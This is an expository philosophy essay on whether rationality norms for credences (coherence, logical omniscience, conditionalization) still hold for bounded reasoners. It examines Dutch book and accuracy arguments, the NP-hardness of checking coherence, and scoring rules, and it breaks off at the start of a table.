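# Accuracy-based and pragmatic justifications of rationality norms for bounded reasoners

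## Credences, rationality norms and reasoners with limited computation

Bayesian epistemology studies how confident a rational person should be in a claim, and how that confidence should change as the person learns more. Its basic notion is the credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person's credences can conflict with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. These credences conflict because six is an even number, so we can identify the mistake without rolling the die.

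Philosophers and statisticians have proposed norms for credences and defended them with two main kinds of argument. The people who devised those arguments mostly had in mind a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no human or computer does. It is much less clear whether the arguments still work for a bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited time, memory or computing power.

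### Three norms

The first norm is coherence, which requires credences to obey the laws of probability. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) gives three such laws. The credence in "X or not X" is 1. No credence is below 0. If a claim divides into alternatives that exclude one another, the credence in the claim is the sum of the credences in the alternatives. The mistake about the die breaks these laws. "Even" divides into "six" and "even but not six", and the credence in "even but not six" cannot be negative, so the credence in "even" cannot be lower than the credence in "six". In general, a coherent person is never more confident in a claim than in anything that follows from it.

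The second norm, logical omniscience, requires certainty about every logical truth. This is already part of coherence, because a logical truth, however complicated, holds in every case, just as "X or not X" does, so it must have the same credence, which is 1. It deserves separate treatment because some weaker versions of coherence keep the addition law but give up omniscience. The norm also applies beyond textbook logic, since anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything provable from them.

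The third norm is conditionalization, and it concerns change. A person who learns a fact E with certainty should move to the credences they earlier held conditional on E:

new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

With a fair die, a person's credence in "six" is 1/6 and their credence in "even" is 1/2. If they learn that the die landed even, they should raise their credence in "six" to 1/6 ÷ 1/2, or 1/3. Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, however, holds that a person can rationally change their beliefs without learning any fact with certainty.

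### Two ways to justify them

A pragmatic justification of a norm tries to show that people who break it will act badly by their own standards. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. According to this argument, incoherent credences commit a person to bets that together lose money whatever happens.

Joyce thought a sure loss was the wrong sort of reason to reject incoherent credences. It shows that someone is imprudent, but he wanted to know what is wrong with incoherent credences *as beliefs*. He offered an accuracy justification, which tries to show that people who break the norm hold beliefs needlessly far from the truth. Credences are more accurate the higher they are in truths and the lower they are in falsehoods. Joyce set out conditions that a reasonable measure of accuracy should meet, and argued that for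 any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world.

Both arguments depend on what happens in every possible world, and their standard forms consider only the *logically* possible worlds. Because of this restriction, each argument supports logical omniscience along with the rest of coherence. The restriction also causes problems for a reasoner who cannot tell which worlds are logically possible.

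### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that computation or proof alone could settle. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people will give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi a credence of about 1/10. The digit has one definite value and there are algorithms that would find it, but nobody has the computing power to run them that far. Mathematicians face this kind of uncertainty all the time. Before trying any divisors, a mathematician can reasonably give a credence of about 1/230 to an arbitrary hundred-digit number being prime, because primes become rarer at a known rate as numbers grow.

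Coherence rules out answers like a credence of 1/10 in each digit, even though that looks like the only sensible response. Suppose the digit is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must have credence 1 in "7" and 0 in every other digit.

Conditionalization also cannot explain how proving a theorem T makes a mathematician more confident in a conjecture H. A coherent reasoner already has credence 1 in T, so conditionalizing on T leaves its credence in H unchanged. Such a reasoner can learn from observation and can come to accept a new axiom, but it never changes its credences just by thinking for longer, which is how mathematicians mostly work.

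The statistician Leonard Savage, a champion of the theory, saw the difficulty. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed, Savage imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox.

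### How hard it is to check for coherence

Even a bounded reasoner who gives up on remote digits can find it hard to stay coherent about ordinary matters. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger 2019) describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three particular genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of patients. The figures for any two of the genes are compatible with the doctor's hypothesis, because two genes at 60% can together cover all the patients, with an overlap of 20%. But if every patient has at least two of the genes, the average number per patient is at least 2, and the average implied by the studies is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A doctor who is certain of the hypothesis and adopts 0.6 as a credence for each gene is therefore incoherent, but this shows only when all three genes are considered together.

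In general, n basic propositions can be true or false in 2^n ways. A set of credences is coherent exactly when a total weight of 1 can be spread over those 2^n cases so that each proposition's credence equals the total weight of the cases in which it is true. The doctor has 8 cases to consider, but for 300 basic propositions the number of cases has 91 digits.

Is there a short cut? Probably not one that always works. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Coherence belongs to it because, if m credences are coherent at all, some suitable spread of weights uses no more than m + 1 of the cases, and anyone who has that spread in hand can verify it without listing the others. "Complete" means that the problem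 is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for checking coherence in general would therefore prove that P equals NP, in other words that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P differs from NP, as most complexity theorists expect, there is no such method. (P versus NP is itself a fine example of logical uncertainty. Many people have strong opinions about it, and nobody has a proof.)

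The 1988 proof uses graph colouring, but an exam timetable illustrates the same point. A college must fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. For each exam and each slot, someone outside the exam office has a credence of 1/3 that the exam is in that slot. They are also certain that no exam occupies two slots and that no two exams with a student in common share a slot. These opinions seem modest, but they may not be coherent.

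These credences are coherent if and only if a workable timetable exists. If there is one, rotating its three slots gives three workable timetables, and a weight of 1/3 on each reproduces the credences exactly. Conversely, if the credences are coherent, some weighting of possible cases reproduces them. Since the three credences for any one exam add up to 1, every case with positive weight must put every exam in exactly one slot without a clash, and so is a workable timetable. Checking these credences for coherence is therefore the same task as finding out whether the college can schedule its exams, which may be beyond anyone if the college is large. Yet each credence concerns at most two basic propositions, and ordinary logical consistency is easy to check for claims that short.

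This NP-completeness result concerns only the worst cases, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues found fast methods for some special cases, for instance when each claim links at most two propositions and the links never form a loop. Most of the difficulty arises even without credences. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) notes that checking linear statements about probabilities for consistency is no harder, in the sense of complexity theory, than checking plain propositional logic. People who simply believe or disbelieve things, without numbers, also face an intractable problem if they want to be consistent.

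Checking for coherence also differs from being coherent. A person can quickly become coherent about any number of everyday propositions by treating every basic one as certainly false and working out the compound ones accordingly. These credences would be absurd, but they would obey the laws of probability. Coherence is computationally demanding for people whose credences must also fit the evidence, as the doctor's must.

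### Arithmetic, where more time does not help

Once the propositions include arithmetic, even the mad strategy fails. Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to cover a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses, and he wanted its probabilities to be accessible, ideally computable. The language of arithmetic is a modest reading of "rich enough". In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that the two requirements conflict on the natural ways of spelling out the probabilities.

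They look first at credences that give 1 to every *truth* of arithmetic, whether or not anyone can prove it. No algorithm computes such credences. They are not even definable in arithmetic, which is a much weaker requirement. A function is definable if some formula in the language of arithmetic fixes its values to any desired precision, and many definable functions are not computable. Logicians can number the sentences of arithmetic, so that formulas about numbers also serve as formulas about sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula picks out exactly the true sentences. If one did, a logician could use it to construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence is not true, which is the liar paradox. If the credences were definable, "has credence 1" would be a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

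An obvious weaker requirement is certainty only about *theorems*, the sentences that the standard axioms (Peano arithmetic) prove. This is still too strong if one keeps Gaifman's condition, a plausible rule about infinity. The rule implies that the credence in "every number has property F" is the limit of the credence in "every number up to n has property F" as n grows. Consider the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, the axioms prove each instance by calculation, so the credence in any finite run of instances is 1, and the limit is also 1. The same reasoning extends to more complicated sentences, so certainty about theorems leads to certainty about all truths, and Tarski's theorem applies again.

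The situation improves if one also drops Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues construct credences that satisfy the remaining laws and are computable in the limit, meaning that a procedure produces a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right value. But nobody can tell at any stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues regard this as useless for finite beings, which seems fair.

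It is also the best anyone can do under those laws, since they go on to prove that no algorithm computes such credences outright. The proof uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem instead of Tarski's theorem. If the credences were computable, one could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation so that the credence in everything accepted so far stays above zero. This would be an algorithm that decides every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

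The timetable problem is a matter of speed, and a big enough computer could solve any given instance. The arithmetical results are a different kind of obstacle, because they hold even for a machine with unlimited memory and no time limit, provided that it must eventually finish. Computable credences over arithmetic do exist, but they have to be held to a weaker standard than coherence, and logical induction is one proposal for that standard.

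### Lapses that nobody could find

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", which suggests that a norm does not apply if nobody can obey it. *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a defence of research into perfectly rational believers, argues against this inference with an example from neurology. Some patients have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else. They cannot give up this belief, whatever proof a doctor offers, but it is still clearly irrational, so being unable to obey a norm does not always excuse violating it.

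Some limitations do seem to excuse a reasoner, though, since few people would call it irrational to forget things. The paper explains this by arguing that strict and lenient verdicts rank states of belief in the same order and differ only in which limitations they hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true. This reconciles the strict and lenient ways of talking, but it doesn't settle which limitations to hold fixed when judging a bounded reasoner. The paper holds that convention and context decide that.

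The pragmatic and accuracy arguments seem firmer, because each is based on a definite harm. In the college example, if no workable timetable exists but nobody could discover this before the exams begin, the modest credences of 1/3 are incoherent. A reasoner who bets on them is sure to lose money on some set of bets, and other credences are closer to the truth in every logically possible case. An ideal reasoner would see this at once, but the actual reasoner could be sure of it only by proving that the exams cannot fit. If these arguments show that incoherence is irrational for an ideal reasoner, do they also show that it is irrational for a reasoner who could not detect it?

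## The two basic arguments on credences that do not sum to one

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. Exactly one of these propositions will be true, so the credences should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. This is one of the simplest kinds of incoherence, and applying both arguments to it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### A sure loss and a needless error

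The betting argument assumes that a person's credences determine which prices they should regard as fair for bets. If their credence in rain is 0.6, they should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If their credence in no rain is also 0.6, the same holds for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not rain. A bookmaker can then sell them both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 0.20 whether or not it rains.

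The accuracy argument needs a measure of how far credences are from the truth, usually the Brier score. Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, traces it to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 because existing ratings gave weather forecasters a reason to report something other than their best forecasts. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If it rains, our person scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each scores 0.50 either way. Our person can therefore work out, without knowing whether it will rain, that the pair (0.5, 0.5) is certain to be more accurate.

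Both arguments can be pictured using a square in which each point is a pair of credences, with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis. Only two corners represent possible outcomes, (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between these corners, because each of those points is a weighted average of the two. De Finetti proved that the same test works for any finite list of propositions, so credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible assignments of truth values. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of those assignments.

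The point (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the hull, so we can draw a line that separates them, for instance the line on which the two coordinates add up to 1.1. This line corresponds to a losing set of bets. The person values a package of one ticket of each kind at 1.20, so they would pay 1.10 for it, but the package is worth less than 1.10 in every possible case. The same picture also shows better credences. The coherent point nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both corners.

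In fact a single arrow gives both results. The arrow from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) has components 0.1 and 0.1. If we read these as stakes, the person buys a tenth of each ticket and loses 0.02, which is also the improvement in the Brier score and the squared length of the arrow. For any finite list of propositions, the loss on these bets and the improvement in the Brier score are both at least the squared length of the arrow in every possible case. (This length is also one natural measure of how incoherent someone is.)

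A slightly harder example shows why the direction of the arrow matters. Let the credences be 0.95 in heavy rain and 0.55 in rain of any kind, numbers taken from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. There are now three possible cases, and the coherent pairs fill the triangle whose corners are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The nearest coherent point is (0.75, 0.75), and the arrow from there to the person's credences is (0.2, −0.2). The minus sign means that the person sells. They buy a ticket on heavy rain for 0.95, sell a ticket on rain for 0.55, and lose in all three cases:

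| Case | Result of the two bets | Brier score of (0.95, 0.55) | Brier score of (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | −0.40 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Light rain | −1.40 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| No rain | −0.40 | 1.205 | 1.125 |

### The two theorems

De Finetti's betting theorem concerns bets in which a person pays q × S for a ticket that is worth S if some proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The stake S can be negative, which amounts to selling the ticket. De Finetti proved that if the person's prices q break the laws of probability, some finite set of these bets loses money in every possible case. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices loses money in every possible case. The argument needs the converse because the threat of a sure loss would give people little reason to obey the laws if obeying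 them did not prevent it.

Both halves depend on what counts as a possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who has credence 1 in every truth of propositional logic but bets against the claim that if a certain thing has a property, then something has it. Propositional logic alone does not prove this claim, yet the person is sure to lose. The laws of probability and the notion of a sure loss must therefore use the same standard of necessity.

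De Finetti also proved the accuracy result for the Brier score. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes how his two criteria, no sure loss at one's fair prices and no rival forecasts with a better Brier score in every case, agree for finite sets. (Its main subject is how prices and forecasts can come apart when there are infinitely many of them.)

Predd and colleagues showed that a large family of scoring rules would do as well as Brier's. The important condition is that the rule be strictly proper, meaning that people expect a lower penalty from the credence they have than from any other. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, a person expects a squared penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they claim 0.65 instead, the expected penalty rises to 0.2425. The theorem also assumes that the list of propositions is finite, that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for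 the individual credences, and that the rule is continuous, so that the penalty never jumps when a credence changes slightly. Under these conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every possible case, and no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every case.

The proof generalises the picture of the square. Each continuous, strictly proper rule comes with its own notion of distance, known as a Bregman divergence, and a set of credences is penalised according to its distance from the truth. For the Brier score this is ordinary squared distance. Let f be the incoherent credences, g the nearest point of the convex hull, and v any possible assignment of truth values. Then

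distance from v to g ≤ distance from v to f − distance from f to g

Moving from f to g thus shortens the distance to every possible truth by at least the distance moved. The distances are not always symmetric, but the inequality holds if we measure them all in the right direction.

Mathematicians have since relaxed some of the conditions. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) no longer requires penalties to add up across propositions. Predd and colleagues left open whether continuity was necessary. Pruss says in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that strict propriety without any continuity is not enough. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) identifies what must replace continuity.

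Neither theorem is about rationality, so each argument needs further premises to reach a norm. The accuracy argument adds that it is irrational to hold credences if another set of credences is more accurate in every case and is not itself beaten in this way. The betting argument adds that credences fix the prices a person should accept for bets, and that it is irrational to have credences that make a sure loss acceptable. Most of the controversy is about these premises and the choice of scoring rule.

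### Must an incoherent person take the bets?

An obvious objection to the betting argument is that the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can always decline to bet. A common reply is that the losing bets only reveal that the person's opinions about fair prices already conflict. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, makes this precise by analogy with logic. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their terms makes them all true. Similarly, Mahtani counts people as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On this reading, the argument for the laws of probability succeeds, but she leaves open whether there is one for conditionalization.

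Alan Hájek found a more awkward problem, which is that for every set of incoherent prices there is a set of bets that guarantees a gain, just as there is one that guarantees a loss. If 0.60 is a fair price for each ticket, the person should be as willing to sell as to buy. If they sell both tickets, they collect 1.20, pay out 1, and make 0.20 for certain. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to be incoherent.

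Hájek's own answer is to let people accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. A coherent person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both tickets at 0.40 each and gain 0.20 for certain. Everyone can now make a sure gain, but only incoherent people will find a sure loss acceptable. This seems to me to repair the argument, though it does not show that incoherent people will actually do worse, since that depends on who offers them bets.

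Brian Hedden's objection goes deeper, because it denies that an incoherent person should find the losing bets acceptable at all. We already have a general theory of how credences should guide choices: multiply the value of each outcome by one's credence in it, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Hedden sees no reason to abandon this rule when the credences are incoherent. Apply it to the ticket on rain at 0.60, assuming that the person values money in proportion to its amount. The ticket brings a profit of 0.40 if it rains and a loss of 0.60 if it doesn't, so its expected value is

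0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12

Declining the ticket has an expected value of 0, so the person should decline. They should pay at most 0.50, and at that price the two tickets cost 1.00 together and the person loses nothing. The basic Dutch book example therefore fails against someone who maximises expected value.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, offers two ways to save the argument. One is to say that people with incoherent credences are permitted either to price bets by expected value or to pay up to credence times stake, as the original argument assumed. On this view, credences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss.

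Intuitions conflict about whether people whose credences do not sum to one may use the old pricing rule. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in a claim and also 0.99 in its negation. Under the old rule, they should pay £98 for a ticket worth £100 if the claim is true, which looks foolish when they are equally confident of losing. But suppose Dima has a credence of 0.01 in rain and 0 in no rain. Under the expected-value rule, she should pay £99 for a £100 ticket on rain, since she gives no weight to the case in which she loses. Surely she may refuse, because she thinks rain very unlikely.

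In the other reply, Pettigrew accepts Hedden's expected-value rule and looks for a different kind of bad choice. Our person is presumably certain that it will either rain or not. Suppose they can have either £11 for sure or a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and £9.50 if it doesn't. The £11 is better in both cases, but its expected value is 1 × 11 = 11, while the ticket's is 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 9.50 = 11.70, so they take the ticket. They avoid the Dutch book but still choose an option that is certain to leave them worse off, which was the problem with accepting the Dutch book.

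Pettigrew proved that people who maximise expected value are safe from such choices exactly when their credences are a coherent set multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. For example, someone with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in no rain and 0.6 in "rain or no rain" makes the same choices as someone with credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so expected value alone cannot show what is wrong with the first person's credences. To deal with the incoherent people in this group, Pettigrew falls back on the old pricing rule for cases like Dima's, in which the credence in the negation is 0. By that rule, the first person would sell for 0.60 a ticket on "rain or no rain" that is certain to pay 1.

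The £11 example depends on treating the sure £11 as one outcome and the ticket as two. If the person instead assessed every option over the same list of basic cases, here rain and no rain, the £11 would come to 13.20 and they would choose it. In general, someone who always did this would never prefer an option that is worse in every case. But then their credences in compound claims would never affect what they did, and they would act as if they had coherent credences. This is also a strange policy to recommend to a bounded reasoner, because the number of basic cases doubles with each new proposition.

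### Why should the scoring rule be strictly proper?

None of this affects the accuracy argument, which does not depend on anyone's choices. Its most disputed premise is that a reasonable scoring rule is strictly proper. The natural alternative to the Brier score is the absolute-value score, which adds up the absolute differences between credences and truth values without squaring them. On this measure our person scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either case. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also scores 1, as does someone with 0 and 0, so with this score the argument does not show that credences should sum to one.

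With three alternatives, by contrast, the absolute-value score can make incoherent credences more accurate than sensible coherent ones in every case. Suppose one of three runners must win a race. A person who gives each runner a credence of 1/3 scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whoever wins. A person who gives each runner a credence of 0 scores 1, because only the winner adds to the total, and a lower score is more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses an example of this kind to show that the accuracy argument has to exclude the absolute-value score.

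The score is not strictly proper, and it encourages exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects an absolute penalty of 0.48 from that credence, 0.47 from a credence of 0.65, and only 0.40 from complete certainty. Is that a reason to reject the score as a measure of accuracy, or only as a way of paying forecasters?

Joyce's original conditions excluded it by requiring the midpoint between two equally inaccurate sets of credences to be more accurate than either. His reason was that extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue. Patrick Maher pointed out that this reason supports only the weaker requirement that the midpoint be *no less* accurate, which admits measures for which the argument fails.

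Later defences mostly appeal to what David Lewis called immodesty. If my credences lead me to expect that some other credences are more accurate, I have a reason to switch to them without any new evidence. Joyce turned this into an argument for strict propriety in 2009. For any coherent set of credences, a person could learn that those numbers are the objective chances, and would then be rational to adopt them. A scoring rule that gave this person a reason to switch to other credences would therefore be a bad measure of accuracy.

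The argument has several gaps. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, observe that some coherent credences could never come from learning the chances, for example certainty that the chance of rain is 1 combined with a credence of 0 in rain. They also point out that Lewis's thought rules out expecting a rival to be strictly better but allows a tie, so it supports propriety but not *strict* propriety, which the theorem needs. A rule that gives every set of credences a penalty of 0, for example, is proper but not strictly proper. Hájek had earlier questioned whether every coherent set could be a set of chances, and the encyclopedia extends his worry to mathematical propositions, which do not seem to have chances. This matters for applying the argument to logical uncertainty.

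Another defence does not rely on chances. Williams and Pettigrew consider someone who has to give the same credence to every proposition on a list. If two out of three are true, they argue, the most accurate choice is 2/3. Among continuous rules whose penalties add up, exactly the strictly proper ones meet this condition. The absolute-value score does not. If one of three runners wins a race, the best uniform credence should be 1/3, but the absolute-value score puts it at 0. A further, practical defence interprets a score as the average loss from the decisions a credence leads to.

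### The charge of circularity

Norton thinks that all such defences assume what they set out to prove. He replaces the 2 in the Brier score with other exponents. With two alternatives, any exponent above 1 still favours credences that add up to 1, so the rain example conceals the problem. With three or more alternatives only an exponent of exactly 2 will do, and even 1.99 or 2.01 ruins the result. Larger changes have spectacular effects. For r alternatives and an exponent n greater than 1, the best uniform credence is

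1 ÷ (1 + (r − 1)^(1/(n − 1)))

With 28 alternatives and an exponent of 4, each credence is 1/4, so the credences add up to 7. All these scores reward confidence in truths and penalise confidence in falsehoods. Norton concludes that the result depends almost entirely on the careful choice of rule and very little on the idea of accuracy. He adds that a strictly proper rule rewards incoherent people for misreporting. For example, someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 who weights the Brier penalty by those credences will get the lowest weighted penalty by reporting 0.5 and 0.5.

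Part of this charge would make every valid argument circular, since the premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion. An argument avoids circularity if someone who had not already accepted the conclusion could have reason to accept the premises. The condition about uniform credences seems to me a plausible candidate for such a premise, since it concerns proportions of truths and never requires credences to add up. Norton could still object to the other conditions. In discussing an earlier argument of Pettigrew's, he compares five credences with errors of 0.1 each to five with four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Adding the errors makes the two sets equally inaccurate, but it is far from obvious that one large error is no worse than five small ones.

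Pruss develops the charge by imagining an opponent who accepts some incoherent credences, provided that impossible claims get 0, certain ones get 1, and no claim gets a higher credence than any claim it entails. The opponent values a gamble by starting from its worst payoff and adding each increase to the next payoff, multiplied by the credence in getting at least that next payoff. By this rule, a ticket on rain at 0.60 is worth −0.60 + 1 × 0.60 = 0 to our person, so it is just acceptable. But the two tickets together have a fixed payoff of −0.20, so our person turns down the pair. Someone who follows this rule always prefers an option that is better in every case.

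Someone who considers some incoherent credences rational would probably still accept that scoring rules should be proper, because they too are drawn to the idea that rational credences never favor replacing themselves with others (immodesty). But they will apply this idea to every set of credences they consider rational, including the incoherent ones, and this leads to a contradiction with the dominance theorem. By the theorem, for any incoherent set, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. The person's own rule for valuing options must then rank the coherent set higher, which violates immodesty if the incoherent set is rational. To avoid the contradiction, they have to reject one of the theorem's other conditions, such as strictness or continuity, decide that no scoring rule is a good measure of accuracy, or deny that every coherent set is rational. Pruss thinks that the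 accuracy argument gives some evidence for coherence, but not very much.

A defender can reply that almost everyone agrees coherent credences can be rational, and the dispute is about whether incoherent ones can be. Requiring immodesty only of coherent credences therefore starts from common ground, whereas requiring it of incoherent ones too assumes the opponent's answer. I find this reply reasonable, but while it should carry some weight with someone with no settled view about incoherent credences, it should carry little with the opponent Pruss describes.

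### Finding the better credences

Even if both arguments succeed, each proves only that something better exists, and neither gives a bounded reasoner a fast way to find it. This difficulty does not arise in the rain example because its convex hull has only two corners. A method that always found the nearest coherent credences would also reveal whether the original ones were coherent, since the distance is zero exactly when they are. So would a method that produced a losing set of bets whenever one existed. Both methods would therefore solve the NP-complete problem of checking for coherence, so neither can be fast in every case unless P equals NP.

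Some coherent credences take little computation to find, but moving to them is not always an improvement. A person who moves from (0.6, 0.6) to certainty of rain becomes coherent, but will have a Brier score of 0 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Whether a move is an improvement can also depend on the scoring rule. In the example with heavy rain, the Brier score leads to credences of 0.75 and 0.75. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, gives a penalty of −ln x for a credence x in a truth and −ln(1 − x) for a credence x in a falsehood. Its nearest coherent point is about (0.83, 0.83), which has a Brier score of about 1.37 if it stays dry, worse than the original 1.205. Credences of 0.75 are an improvement by both rules here, but the dominance theorem does not guarantee that there are always credences that improve on the original by both rules.

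The difficulty is clearest with a single sentence of logic. Suppose a person knows that it is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, has no idea which, and gives it a credence of 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes them to a sure loss, and that they might avoid the loss by guessing 0 or 1, although 0.5 fits their evidence better. They also know that one of those two extremes is more accurate than 0.5 in every logically possible case, but not which one. If they pick an extreme by tossing a coin, their expected Brier penalty is 0.5, whereas keeping a credence of 0.5 guarantees a penalty of 0.25.

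## Accuracy as average success across unknown decisions

People often have to settle on a credence before they know what they will use it for. Someone may later use their morning credence in rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive, or cancel a picnic, and each decision calls for a different level of confidence. One way to judge the credence in advance is by how well it would serve on average across all the decisions that might depend on it. Mark Schervish, in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), proved a theorem which implies that this average is a proper scoring rule. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), uses the theorem to argue that accuracy can get its value from practical success.

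### From one decision to many

In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. With a credence of x in rain, she expects to lose 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she takes it if x is above 2/5.

Alice's choice depends on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one. If it rains, leaving the umbrella at home makes her 3 worse off than taking it. If it stays dry, taking it makes her 2 worse off than leaving it. Dividing both figures by their sum, 5, gives 3/5 and 2/5. Any yes-or-no decision about a proposition has this form. The person acts if their credence is above a threshold q. If the proposition is true, a credence below q produces a loss of 1 − q, because the person wrongly fails to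 act. If it is false, a credence above q produces a loss of q, because the person wrongly acts. We then multiply the loss by the stakes, which are 5 in Alice's case.

A single decision is a crude test of a credence. Alice makes the same choice with a credence of 0.45 as with 0.95, so both get the same penalty. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares ways of combining two experts' probabilities. If the experts say 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. These lead to the same choice at a threshold of 0.5 but different choices at 0.6.

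Now suppose the person doesn't know which threshold they will face. Let m(q) be the probability density of facing a decision with threshold q, multiplied by its expected stakes. The average losses for a credence x are then

penalty if true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

penalty if false = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

Suppose someone with a credence of x uses a higher credence y to make decisions. This changes only the decisions with thresholds q between x and y, where they now act when they otherwise wouldn't. Their expected loss at each of these thresholds is (1 − x)q if they act and x(1 − q) if they don't. Acting therefore increases their expected loss by q − x, which is positive. The same reasoning applies to lower credences, so the rule is proper. If every range of thresholds has some weight, any move away from x increases the expected loss, and the rule is strictly proper.

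Nearly every proper rule for a single proposition is an average of this kind. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, notes that Schervish's basic formula covers the left-continuous rules and that a more complicated version covers the rest. The absolute-value score is not such an average. Its penalty changes at a constant rate as the credence moves, so each threshold q would need a weight of 1/(1 − q) if the proposition is true and 1/q if it is false. These weights agree only at q = 1/2, so no expectations about future decisions could produce this score. A pragmatist therefore has a reason to prefer strictly proper rules without relying on immodesty or objective chances.

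### Even and uneven weights

If every threshold has the same weight, m(q) = 1, the penalties are

(1 − x)²/2 if the proposition is true, and x²/2 if it is false,

which is half the Brier score. Levinstein describes a bet that produces the full score. A ticket pays 2 if it rains, and its price is drawn at random between 0 and 2. Someone with a credence of 0.6 will buy it at any price below 1.20. If it rains, they have missed a profit whenever the price was above 1.20, and averaged over all prices this comes to 0.16. If it stays dry, their average loss is 0.36. These are exactly the Brier penalties, (1 − 0.6)² and 0.6².

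Different expectations about which decisions we will face lead to different scoring rules. Suppose an electrician often has to decide whether to treat a cable as dead. Touching a live cable is about 99 times as bad as needlessly switching off the supply, so most of the important thresholds are near 0.99. We can represent this by giving every threshold a weight of 1 and adding 1,000 to the weight of those between 0.985 and 0.995, which gives that band about 91% of the total weight. A credence below the band then receives an extra penalty of 0.1 if the cable is dead, and one above the band receives an extra penalty of 9.9 if it is live.

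| Credence that the cable is dead | Even weights: dead | Even weights: live | Mostly near 0.99: dead | Mostly near 0.99: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
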